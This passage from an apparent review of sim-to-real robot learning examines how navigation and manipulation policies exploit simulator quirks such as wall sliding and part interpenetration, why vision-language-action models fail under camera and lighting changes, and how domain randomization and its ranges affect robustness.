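### Did the policies depend on sliding?

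Running the same policies with sliding on and off is close to the repair test. This table gives each policy's SPL in the virtual copy of the room and on the robot. "Noise" is the random movement error during training, relative to the level other researchers had measured on the robot.

| Sensor | Training | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
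| Depth camera | No sliding, noise 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth camera | No sliding, noise 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, noise 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, noise 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour camera | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Colour camera | No sliding, noise 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
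| Colour camera | No sliding, noise 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Sliding helps any robot that bumps into things, whatever it learned in training. All but one of the policies trained without sliding also scored lower when the team switched it off, even though they can't have learned to exploit it.

The policies trained with sliding did lose more, though, most clearly in a second test that used scans of furnished homes, offices and other buildings. In that test, turning sliding off cut their average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34, while the average for the other six policies fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The extra loss of about 0.1 is the study's best evidence that training with sliding had made policies rely on it.

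Kadian and colleagues' own table doesn't support their claim that policies trained with sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. On the real robot, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61, and the other six averaged 0.55. Among the policies with a colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best by a wide margin.

The table can't show whether training with sliding helps, because the policies trained with sliding were also the only ones trained without noise. The noise may well have hurt the policies trained without sliding. The simulator predicted the robot's performance best without noise, and the team suspects that its noise model was unrealistic. The test room was also fairly simple, with large boxes instead of furniture. A policy that relies on sliding might do worse in a cluttered home, as the second simulated test suggests, but the team didn't test the robot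 in one.

I think the study gives good evidence that sliding distorted the simulated scores, but much weaker evidence that learning to slide made the real robot drive worse.

### How the setting survived

Batra and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge switched sliding off because of these findings. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes the same problem in another navigation project, where policies tended to hit obstacles instead of avoiding them. The researchers on that project also blocked forward movement after a collision, and their final policy was more cautious.

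But Habitat still allowed sliding by default. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the published code of six navigation methods and found that five switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, included a configuration file that turned sliding off, but nothing in the code seemed to use that file. When Monaci and colleagues installed and ran the code as recommended, sliding was on during both training and testing.

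FGPrompt was designed to find the place where a given photo was taken. It used a small neural network trained entirely by reinforcement learning, and its reported success rate was 92%. A competing method, DEBiT, reached 94% but needed a much larger network that had first been trained to compare pairs of images. The small network therefore seemed able to do nearly as well without this extra training.

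Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under identical conditions, with these success rates:

| Training and test | FGPrompt design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Same policy, tested without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Same policy after further training without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| New policy, trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

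Without sliding, the small network came nowhere near DEBiT. Most of its apparent success had depended on one simulator setting.

The second row shows the repair test, in which both policies lost about 30 percentage points. In many of the failed runs, the robot stayed stuck against an obstacle far from the goal until time ran out. The reward function helps explain this, because it gave reward for getting closer to the goal and subtracted a small amount for each step, but had no penalty for collisions. Turning 90 degrees away from a wall takes nine commands in this task and brings the robot no closer to the goal, while sliding along the wall still gains reward.

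A new DEBiT policy trained without sliding recovered 22 of the 31 lost points. Most of the loss therefore came from the earlier policy relying on sliding when it didn't need to, and only about nine points were lost because the task is harder without sliding.

The FGPrompt result is more puzzling because the policy trained without sliding did worse than the one trained with it, even when tested without sliding. Monaci and colleagues think that a policy that keeps getting stuck early in training rarely sees the goal, so it never learns to recognise it. They tested this by freezing the part of each network that processes images and training a small add-on to estimate where the goal photo was taken. The estimates were within two metres and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases for the network trained with sliding, compared with 31.9% for the network trained without it. A policy can therefore learn something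 useful from an unrealistic simulator along with a bad habit, and further training without sliding kept some of the benefit. All of these tests were in simulation, so we don't know how often the policies would have hit things on a real robot.

The same setting still affects published results. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested robots that follow written directions through buildings. The success rate of one system, OmniNav, fell from 67.5% to 31.4% when the simulator no longer allowed sliding. Depending on the system, 44% to 91% of the successes that had involved a collision became failures. So did 11% to 42% of the collision-free successes, presumably because runs vary or the collision count missed some contacts. The system that ranked first by success rate also had the highest rate of successes with collisions.

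New simulators still include sliding. *Image2Sim* (2026) calls its version "physically plausible". That description may fit a robot that can scrape along a wall, but not one whose bumper stops it.

### Pushing parts through each other

A robot arm that assembles parts has to touch them, so its simulator can't treat every contact as a failure. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. Their simulator took 120 physics steps a second. A peg moving at ten centimetres per second travels 0.8 millimetres in one step, which is more than the clearance, so it can end up inside the wall of the hole.

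When simulated parts overlap, the physics engine pushes them apart, but a policy that keeps pressing can maintain some overlap. If the reward depends on how close the peg is to its final position, the policy may earn more by pressing the peg into the socket wall than by searching for the hole. A real peg can't enter the wall, so the same policy would press it against the metal.

Tang and colleagues added a check for this. For each training episode, the program picks 1,000 points on and inside the simulated peg, calculates how far any of them lie inside the socket, and records the greatest depth, d. If d is more than one millimetre, training ignores the episode. Otherwise, the program multiplies the episode's return by

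$$w = 1 - \tanh\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right)$$

An episode without overlap keeps its full return. The constant ε_d sets how quickly the weight falls as the overlap grows, and an overlap equal to ε_d leaves 24% of the return. The policy can still learn from episodes with slight overlaps, which are unavoidable in this kind of simulation, but it gets a higher return by keeping the parts separate.

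The team tested four versions of training in simulation, each with 1,000 trials for each of five random seeds. The success rate never exceeded 40% when the team trained without the check, only discarded the deep overlaps, or only reduced the returns. With both measures, it was between 84.9% and 87.6%, depending on how much overlap the team allowed in a successful trial. The narrow range suggests that few of these successes involved a deep overlap.

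This is strong evidence that the check helps, but weaker evidence that the other policies had learned a successful exploit. If they had been inserting pegs through the socket wall, their success rates should have been high when the team counted every success, however deep the overlap, but the rates were still below 40%. I suspect these policies got stuck pressing against the socket, where a slight overlap brought the peg a little closer to its target but never all the way in. That would still exploit the reward for getting closer, without completing the task.

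On a real Franka arm, the trained policies fully inserted pegs, gears and electrical plugs in 100 of 120 attempts. Most failures happened because the part slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole. The team did not use force sensors, which they considered expensive, noisy and fragile, so we can't tell from these results how hard the arm pressed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of safety in robotic manipulation, warns more generally that a policy can still complete its task after transfer even though an assumption that made it safe in simulation no longer holds.

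### How a position error becomes a force

Contact forces are especially hard to transfer. *TDC* (2026) notes that simulators use simplified contact models, which can't fully reproduce real contact even after careful system identification. Many assembly policies therefore don't command forces at all. They set a target position for the gripper, and a controller pulls the arm towards it with the same kind of spring rule as for a single joint:

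$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

If something solid is in the way, the arm stops short of the target and keeps pressing.

Tang and colleagues found that friction in the real arm's joints made it stop a few millimetres short of its targets. Normally, each command sets a new target a little way from the arm's current position. They set each new target relative to the previous one instead, so that small errors build up until the arm overcomes the friction. This reduced the error to about two millimetres, compared with 4.45 for the manufacturer's controller.

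Suppose the peg is resting on the rim of the hole and the policy commands half a millimetre downwards 60 times a second, with a stiffness K of 1,000 newtons per metre. With the normal method, the target stays half a millimetre below the peg and the force is half a newton. With the changed method, which corrects for friction, the target is 30 millimetres below the peg after one second and the force has grown to 30 newtons. Control engineers call this build-up *windup*, and it can start as soon as the arm touches something. The team developed a second version that limits it.

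### Letting the policy feel the contact

*InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured contact forces on a real robot. The tightest holes had a nominal clearance of 0.02 millimetres, and the policy got the hole's position only from an earlier calibration. If that position is slightly wrong, the policy presses the peg onto the rim of the hole.

The team trained one policy with only position and motion data and another that also received the force on the gripper's fingertips. They randomly scaled the simulated force during training and sometimes set it to zero for a whole episode, which is a form of domain randomization.

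They then gave both policies deliberately wrong hole positions on the real robot:

| Error in hole position | Policy | Successful insertions | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 mm | Without force data | 31 of 45 | 3.08 N |
| 0–3 mm | With force data | 38 of 45 | 2.65 N |
| 2–3 mm only | Without force data | 7 of 15 | 3.25 N |
| 2–3 mm only | With force data | 11 of 15 | 2.71 N |

Force data lowered the mean peak force by 14%, from a level that was already fairly low. The difference in success could be partly due to chance, but it was larger in tests without an added position error. Across four hole shapes, the policy with force data succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts and the policy without it in 45 of 80.

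The reward did not penalize contact force, and its penalty on large and abrupt commands applied to both policies, so the lower force was probably a by-product of finding the hole sooner. In a simulated test with a wrong hole position, the policy with force data moved the peg about five millimetres closer to the true centre on average, compared with two millimetres for the other policy.

A robot can also learn to press because of its reward rather than an error in the simulator. Earlier insertion methods often rewarded the peg for getting closer to its final position in any direction, so a policy could earn reward by moving the peg down before it was above the hole. Ma and colleagues instead reduced the reward for moving down whenever the peg was out of line with the hole. On a hexagonal hole with 0.1 millimetres of clearance, policies trained with this reward succeeded in 98.2% of simulated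 attempts near the end of training. With the older kind of reward, success stayed near zero unless the team first trained the policy on a shallower insertion.

### A table six millimetres too high

A softer gripper can limit the force without any change to the policy. Engineers call this softness *mechanical compliance*. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (2026), Hughes and colleagues at EPFL tested this approach by training a policy to pick up objects in a simulator where everything was rigid, then fitting the compliant gripper only on the real robot.

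In one test, the table was six millimetres higher than it should have been:

| Gripper | Runs with a safety stop | Runs in which the robot lifted the object |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Compliant | 16.7% | 63.3% |

Such a small error matters when the arm is stiff. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, a target six millimetres inside the table produces a force of 30 newtons. Adding a gripper with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre lowers the combined stiffness to about 830 newtons per metre and the force to five newtons, because the gripper takes up most of the error by bending. These stiffness values are illustrative, not measurements from the EPFL robot.

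The safety stops came from an ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality, not a demonstrated exploit. The researchers changed the table's height on purpose, and nothing suggests that the policy had earned any reward in training from a wrong table height. The same policy would probably have hit the simulated table too if they had raised it by six millimetres.

Compliance would also soften the impact if a policy had learned to press through simulated objects, but the policy would still be pressing. An engineer therefore can't tell from a drop in safety stops which of the two problems the robot had. A gripper that bends is also harder to position exactly. Engineers can get a similar effect in software by lowering the stiffness K in the arm's controller. According to *TDC*, such controllers are usually equally soft in every direction, although a robot inserting a peg may need to yield sideways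 while still pushing firmly downwards.

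## Why do controllers fail when lighting or surfaces change?

A policy that works from camera images can fail because someone has moved a lamp, changed the tablecloth or knocked the camera. Training in simulation makes such failures more likely, because simulated sensor data is cleaner and more regular than real data. In most tests, though, a change of light does less harm than a moved camera or object. A new surface can also change the physics. If it is softer or more slippery than the simulated one, the robot can drop what it is holding even when it sees everything correctly.

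### What simulated sensors leave out

Many fast simulators treat a camera as an ideal pinhole. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, this leaves out lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that appears when a sensor records a moving scene row by row. Simulated depth cameras usually take exact distances from the scene's geometry, while real ones lose data at object edges and pick up interference from ambient light. Simulated joint sensors are often ideal too. Simulators that do add noise commonly draw the errors from a bell curve of fixed width.

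Real errors rarely behave like that. A stereo depth camera, for example, compares two images and measures how many pixels a point shifts between them. If f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the lenses, a small error δd in that shift causes a depth error of

$$\delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{f\,b}\,\delta d$$

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses five centimetres apart. A matching error of a fifth of a pixel then makes the depth wrong by 1.7 millimetres at half a metre and by 2.7 centimetres at two metres. Simulated noise of a fixed size can match the error at only one of these distances.

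Real errors also persist over time. If each reading of a joint angle has an independent error of about 0.01 radians, the average of 100 readings is accurate to about 0.001 radians. But if the sensor is 0.01 radians out of place, every reading has the same error and averaging doesn't help. A policy trained with independent noise can learn to average out the noise without learning to cope with a constant offset.

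The simulated scene may also be too regular, with the same light, textures and camera position in every episode. When the camera never moves, each pixel always shows the same spot on the table, so the policy can link pixels directly to arm movements. If the real camera turns by five degrees, an object a metre away appears to shift by almost nine centimetres. Moving the camera tends to do more harm than dimming a lamp, probably because a dimmer lamp changes the colours in the image but not the positions of the objects.

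### Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts success during training but not elsewhere. Suppose a can's position in training varies around one spot with a standard deviation of five millimetres, and the gripper tolerates an error of two centimetres. A policy that always reaches for that spot will miss about once in 16,000 attempts, so learning to locate the can would barely improve its performance in training. If someone then moves the can ten centimetres, the policy will miss every time.

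A policy can also fail without learning a shortcut. It may correctly look for the can's shape but not recognise it under red light, because no training image was red. Success could drop by the same amount in both cases. To tell the two causes apart, an engineer can separate the suspected cue from the real target, for example by taking the can away, and see which one the robot follows.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, ran tests of this kind on vision-language-action models. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led the SimuGuard audit.) The standard LIBERO tests reuse the training tasks with slightly shifted objects, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time. The team told a model to put the salad dressing in the basket and then changed the scene:

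- When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup.
- When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for its usual place and grasped at nothing.
- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

They also moved the target object by increasing distances. Two models, OpenVLA and π0, always failed when the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position. A stronger model, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at up to about 0.4 units. If the units are metres, these shifts are fairly large, but the arm typically went to the old position, as expected if the models relied on a shortcut. The salad dressing cases are individual examples, so they show that the shortcut exists but not how common it is.

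In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the team asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

The models do use their cameras, since success also fell almost to zero when the team blacked out every image. They may use the images to recognise the scene and guide the grasp while relying on memory for roughly where the object should be. But an all-black image is itself unfamiliar, so this test is inconclusive.

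These shortcuts are not simulator exploits in the sense used here, because most of the models learned by copying demonstrations, without a reward, and a fixed camera is not an error in the simulator's calculations. Demonstrations on a real robot can teach the same shortcuts if a person always puts the can in the same place.

### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO tasks while changing one factor at a time. The table gives success rates, including those of OpenVLA-OFT with and without a camera on the robot's wrist.

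| Change | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera position | 28.5% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.5% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| Light | 61.0% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
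| Background | 67.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

On average, changing the lighting reduced success about as much as changing the layout, and far less than moving the camera or changing the starting pose. But success under changed lighting varied widely between models, from 4.4% to 91.6%. The three models whose success dropped most had no wrist camera. A wrist camera sees the object from close up, where lighting affects the view less. When the team blacked out only the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

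The ranking also depends on how large each change was, and there is no natural way to match an amount of dimming to a camera movement. The camera changes included doubling the camera's distance from the scene and moving it around the scene by tens of degrees, much more than an accidental knock would move it.

Newer models have improved unevenly. The following results come from the same benchmark in 2026:

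- *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94.9% success under changed light for a model called ABot-M0, but 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a different starting pose.
- *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% with a different starting pose and 86.8% under changed light, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.
- The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses just 1.6 percentage points under changed light, but a moved camera cuts its success to 9.8%.

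All three still struggle when the camera is moved, though this weakness is avoidable. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more varied scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

A policy that relies on a wrist camera can fail if that camera moves slightly. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts under different shadows and colours of light, and across a 500-fold range of brightness. They tolerated some movement of the external camera, but to succeed they usually needed the wrist camera to stay very close to its normal position.

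#### Mild and strong changes

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. Even the mildest changes usually lowered success rates by more than 20 percentage points. Image compression that a person would barely notice cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. Several other mild changes had almost the same effect, so something else about the altered runs may have lowered all the scores.

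Comparing the mild and strong versions of each change largely avoids this problem. These are averages for five of the models, which succeeded in 91.8% of unaltered runs:

| Change | Mild to strong setting | Success, mild | Success, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity, up or down | 0.1 to 0.75 | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| Noise in joint angles | 0.01 to 0.05 radians | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Camera position | 5° and 1 cm to 15° and 5 cm | 60.5% | 32.8% |
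| Motion blur | 5 to 15 pixels | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| Noise in gripper position | 1 cm and 5° to 5 cm and 15° | 58.4% | 20.5% |

Much stronger light changes made hardly any difference, while a camera shift of at most 15 degrees and five centimetres nearly halved the success rate. Noise in the gripper's reported position did the most harm. On a real arm, software calculates that position from the joint angles, so noise in the angles and noise in the position would occur together. An error of 0.05 radians in a shoulder joint 60 centimetres from the gripper shifts the calculated position by three centimetres.

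Models also differ in how much they depend on these readings. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the readings with zeros, TBD-VLA's success rate fell to 0.5%, while π0.5 still succeeded in 70.5% of attempts.

#### Two changes at once

In a real room, several things usually change at once. Suppose a new light leaves a policy with 90% of its usual successes and a moved camera leaves it with 60%. If the effects are independent, both together should leave 54%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, 2,000 times each, and it consistently did worse than this calculation would predict. However, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Xie and colleagues in which, for most pairs, neither change made the other's effect worse. Testing one change at a time may therefore give results that are too optimistic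 for some policies, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Changed light on real robots

Dimming a real room may hardly change what the robot sees. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket with a small arm. He tested them at about 520 lux, then at about 45 lux with the lamps off and the windows covered. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

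The room was 11.5 times darker, but the images from the front camera were only 3% darker and those from the wrist camera 19% darker. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, which probably explains why the images darkened so little, although Cowling did not repeat the test with fixed exposure. The result is little evidence of how the policies would handle dark images, because they never received any. The test also had too few attempts to rule out a drop of ten percentage points.

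*Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a similar result for lighting but a much larger drop in success when the camera view changed. Cutting the light from about 300 to 27 lux reduced one policy's successes from 49 to 46 out of 50, with all three extra failures on the same task. Rotating the camera view by about 13 degrees left only 11 successes out of 50.

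Two larger studies changed several factors separately on real robots. In *RoboSnap*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on real demonstrations of ten tasks. Jin and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT only in simulation, varying the backgrounds, lights, clutter, camera positions and table heights, and tested it on five tasks.

| Change on the real robot | Trained on real demonstrations | Trained only in simulation |
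|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| Light | 26.3% | 44.7% |
| Background objects | 29.0% | not tested |
| Table surface | 25.7% | 37.8% |
| Different objects of the same type | not tested | 41.4% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | not tested | 25.3% |
| Target object moved | 16.7% | not tested |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | not tested |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 5.7% | not tested |

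The columns come from different robots and tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In both columns, performance fell by about six percentage points when the lighting changed, and by much more under other changes. The first column also shows that a policy can depend heavily on camera position and starting pose even if it was never trained in a simulator.

A controller can fail more often on a real robot if its training simulator was too regular. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model without any variation, it succeeded in only 14 of 120 attempts on the real robot, even with a plain background and no changes. The version trained with variation succeeded in 61.

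Changes in the colour or direction of light can still be a serious problem. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) used a programmable lamp to test policies that relied on a single external camera. One baseline did much worse under strong side shadows and a blue highlight, but not under dim light. This fits Cowling's result, since automatic exposure can brighten a dark image but can't remove a shadow.

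Training also affects how well a controller handles new lighting. *RoboAug* (2026) tested real robots under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, some of which changed during the task. On one task, a policy trained with the paper's method succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy trained with an older method.

### Glass, polished metal and missing depth

Depth cameras avoid many problems with light and colour, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth data usually has a smaller reality gap than colour images. Transparent and shiny objects are an exception. A depth camera may measure the distance to the table behind a drinking glass instead of the distance to the glass. Polished metal can reflect the camera's light away, which leaves a hole in the data, or show a reflection that seems to lie behind the surface.

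A simulator that computes depth from exact geometry shows the glass as clearly as a cardboard box. A policy trained on this data learns to look for a solid shape that the real camera may never detect, so it might reach through the glass and knock it over. This would be an ordinary mismatch, because the perfect depth data was useful during training and the policy never had to work without it. The real-robot tests above did not single out transparent or shiny objects, so they don't show how often this happens.

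### When a surface changes the physics

Friction limits what a robot can hold, and a camera can't measure it directly. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object, each with force N. Friction at each finger can support at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient, so holding an object of mass m requires

$$2\mu N \ge mg \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

For a one-kilogram object, each finger must press with at least 6.1 newtons if μ is 0.8, and with 12.3 newtons if it is 0.4. A policy trained at 0.8 might learn to press with seven newtons, especially if its reward penalizes effort. If μ is actually 0.4, friction can then support only 5.6 of the object's 9.8 newtons of weight. The object slides out of the grip and falls ten centimetres in about a fifth of a second.

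Even at a friction coefficient of 0.8, a grip of seven newtons fails if the robot accelerates the object upwards at more than about 1.4 metres per second squared.

The robot drops the more slippery object because of an ordinary mismatch between the simulator and reality, like the weak simulated knee motors that caused stumbling in the earlier example. A new policy trained at a friction coefficient of 0.4 would learn to squeeze harder.

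Some tasks tolerate large changes in physics. When Chen and colleagues changed the friction and mass of LIBERO objects by up to a factor of two, the five models in the table above succeeded in 64.6% of attempts, compared with 63.5% for the mildest changes. This may be because the simulated gripper squeezes much harder than it needs to. Jin and colleagues generated training data with almost no friction or gravity. Their policies did worse on the real robot, but poor image quality did more harm than the distorted physics.

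#### The cardboard box

Tasks that depend on precise contact leave less margin for error. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to turn a cardboard box about 60 centimetres long. They used a simulator to generate thousands of variations of one human demonstration, including some in which the robot recovered from small errors. The simulated box was rigid, with a friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2.

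The real robot failed mainly because of slipping. Dai and colleagues think this happened because real cardboard gives way under pressure and its edges become rounder. This lowers the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back.

The direction matters because a contact holds only if the force stays within a certain angle of the perpendicular to the surface. That angle is arctan μ, where μ is the friction coefficient, or about 39 degrees when μ is 0.8. A hand that pushes at 32 degrees holds the box. If the cardboard gives way and its surface tilts ten degrees in the wrong direction, the angle becomes 42 degrees and the hand slips, even though the friction coefficient is still 0.8. Varying the friction of a rigid box in training doesn't fully reproduce this effect.

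In the fastest task, the robot flips the box in less than half a second. The policy succeeded in 93% of simulated attempts and 82% of real ones. With 40 attempts in each setting, the difference is about four attempts and could be due to chance. A simpler policy, trained without the recovery examples, succeeded in 38% of simulated attempts and 35% of real ones. The recovery training therefore affected success much more than the move from simulation to reality did. The explanation for the slips is plausible, but repeating the task with a rigid box covered in the same cardboard would test it directly.

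#### Slippery and soft ground

The same limit applies to a robot's feet. On flat ground, a legged robot's feet will slide if it speeds up or brakes at more than μg on average, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. That limit is 7.8 metres per second squared on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only 2.9 on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.3. A policy that learned to brake at 5 metres per second squared would stop safely on the higher-friction floor but skid on the wet one.

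Soft ground changes the timing of each step. A foot that carries 75 newtons sinks 15 millimetres into a mat with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre. If the policy learned on a hard floor, it may push off before the mat can fully support the leg. Real ground also varies from one step to the next. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators typically ignore this variation or reduce it to simple random noise.

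These calculations show how a legged robot could fail but don't estimate how often it does. The controlled tests in this section all used robot arms, which drop an object when they lose their grip. Their results can't simply be applied to walking, because a legged robot may fall when it loses its footing.

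## Which training methods prevent exploits, and what do they cost?

If a robot may have to walk on a wet floor, an engineer can make some of the simulated floors slippery. Varying the simulator this way also makes exploits harder to learn, because a trick that needs one exact setting no longer works reliably. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes methods that make the simulator more accurate from methods that help the policy tolerate its errors. Penalties for heat, abrupt commands or overlapping parts each target one known problem. Broader methods, such as varying the simulator, can also stop some exploits that nobody has thought of.

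### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return over a whole population of simulators:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

As before, θ stands for the policy's parameters and ξ for one simulator's settings. The engineer chooses the distribution p, and the training program usually draws new settings from it for each episode.

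Suppose a simulator has two settings, floor friction and contact softness. Ordinary walking earns 60 points at any setting. Vibrating the feet earns 100 points if each setting lies within its own narrow band, and 10 points otherwise. If training uses a single simulator whose settings both lie within their bands, the controller will learn to vibrate its feet.

Now let both settings vary independently, with each band covering a fifth of its range. Both settings match in only one version out of 25, so vibration earns an average of

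$$0.04 \times 100 + 0.96 \times 10 = 13.6$$

Walking still earns 60 and wins easily. Vibration would win only if it worked in more than about 56% of the versions.

A fast, crouched run might earn 80 points in every version of the simulator, however widely friction and softness vary, because no version includes motor heat. Training would then select it over walking, although on the real robot the motors would shut down and the run would earn 20. Varying friction and softness can also leave a faulty contact routine in place, because every version runs the same code.

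Memory complicates the first result because a policy that infers from recent sensor readings which simulator version it is in could vibrate in the matching versions and walk in the rest, earning 61.6 points on average. Many current policies receive a history of readings. On the real robot, such a policy would vibrate only if the readings resembled those from a matching version, so the exploit would be less common but still possible.

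In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed randomly varying every simulator feature that has no basis in reality, so that controllers can't rely on those features. He warned that this works only if the different versions of these features have nothing in common that a controller could use.

Adding noise to the simulator does not by itself prevent exploits. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues gave their simulator more noise than the real robot experienced. The extra noise was present in every trial, and some controllers evolved to use it. These controllers scored reliably in simulation but "failed miserably" on the robot. Jakobi therefore recommended varying the noise level from trial to trial.

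A very crude simulator can be enough if it is varied in the right way. Jakobi evolved controllers for the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. The robot had to remember which side it had passed a light on and turn that way at a junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and treated the walls as parts of an endless straight corridor. Controllers that did reliably well in it also worked on the real robot.

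#### A spring that no setting could produce

Changing a simulator's settings has the same effect on the robot's motion as adding extra torque to its joints. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, write this as

$$M\ddot{q} + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_{\text{extra}}(s, \xi)$$

The terms on the left are the torques due to inertia, motion, gravity and contact in the unchanged simulator, q̈ is the joint acceleration, and s is the robot's state. The simulator's equations limit what the extra torque can be. If they don't model springy joints, no choice of ξ will produce a spring's torque.

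The team tested this with TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid that weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained policies in one simulator and ran them in another, where they could add a spring to each joint. They tried ordinary randomization, random forces and their own method, in which a small neural network with random weights adds a torque of up to 50 newton-metres to each joint, depending on the robot's state. The weights change with every episode, so the policy trains on many patterns of error.

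These are the average speeds when the command was 0.8 metres per second:

| Training method | Normal joints | High joint friction and damping | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized settings | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random state-dependent torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The policies trained with randomized settings reached only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints, so better tuning might have helped them. On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a gym mat six centimetres thick, every policy trained with randomized settings fell, while all those trained with state-dependent torques stayed up.

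Cha and colleagues measured tolerance of ordinary mismatches and did not look for exploits. Their method should make some exploits harder to learn, because the joints respond differently in each episode. It wouldn't help with overheating, because extra torque has no heating effect in a simulator that doesn't model motor temperature.

### How wide should the ranges be?

Wide ranges can make a policy cautious. Consider a legged robot that has to stop from two metres per second without skidding. Its feet can brake it at no more than μg, so the shortest stopping distance is

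$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The robot's stopping distance is about 25 centimetres on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8. If training includes coefficients down to 0.3 and falls are heavily penalised, a policy that can't sense friction may learn to brake gently enough for the most slippery floor. It then needs 68 centimetres to stop on any floor. If the engineer first measures the floors, finds none below 0.6 and limits training to that range, the distance drops to 34 centimetres.

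*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring first and then randomizing whatever uncertainty remains. It also advises against implausible combinations of settings. Doubling a robot's weight without changing its inertia, for instance, would train the policy on a robot that can't exist. With too much variation, training may not find a good policy.

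Engineers often choose randomization ranges by trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied fairly few settings over wide ranges, and found no clear benefit on the real robot from randomizing the motor gains. Policies trained with and without randomization scored about the same in simulation, and those trained without it were slightly slower. So randomization doesn't always make policies slower, but simulated scores may not be enough to tell whether it has helped.

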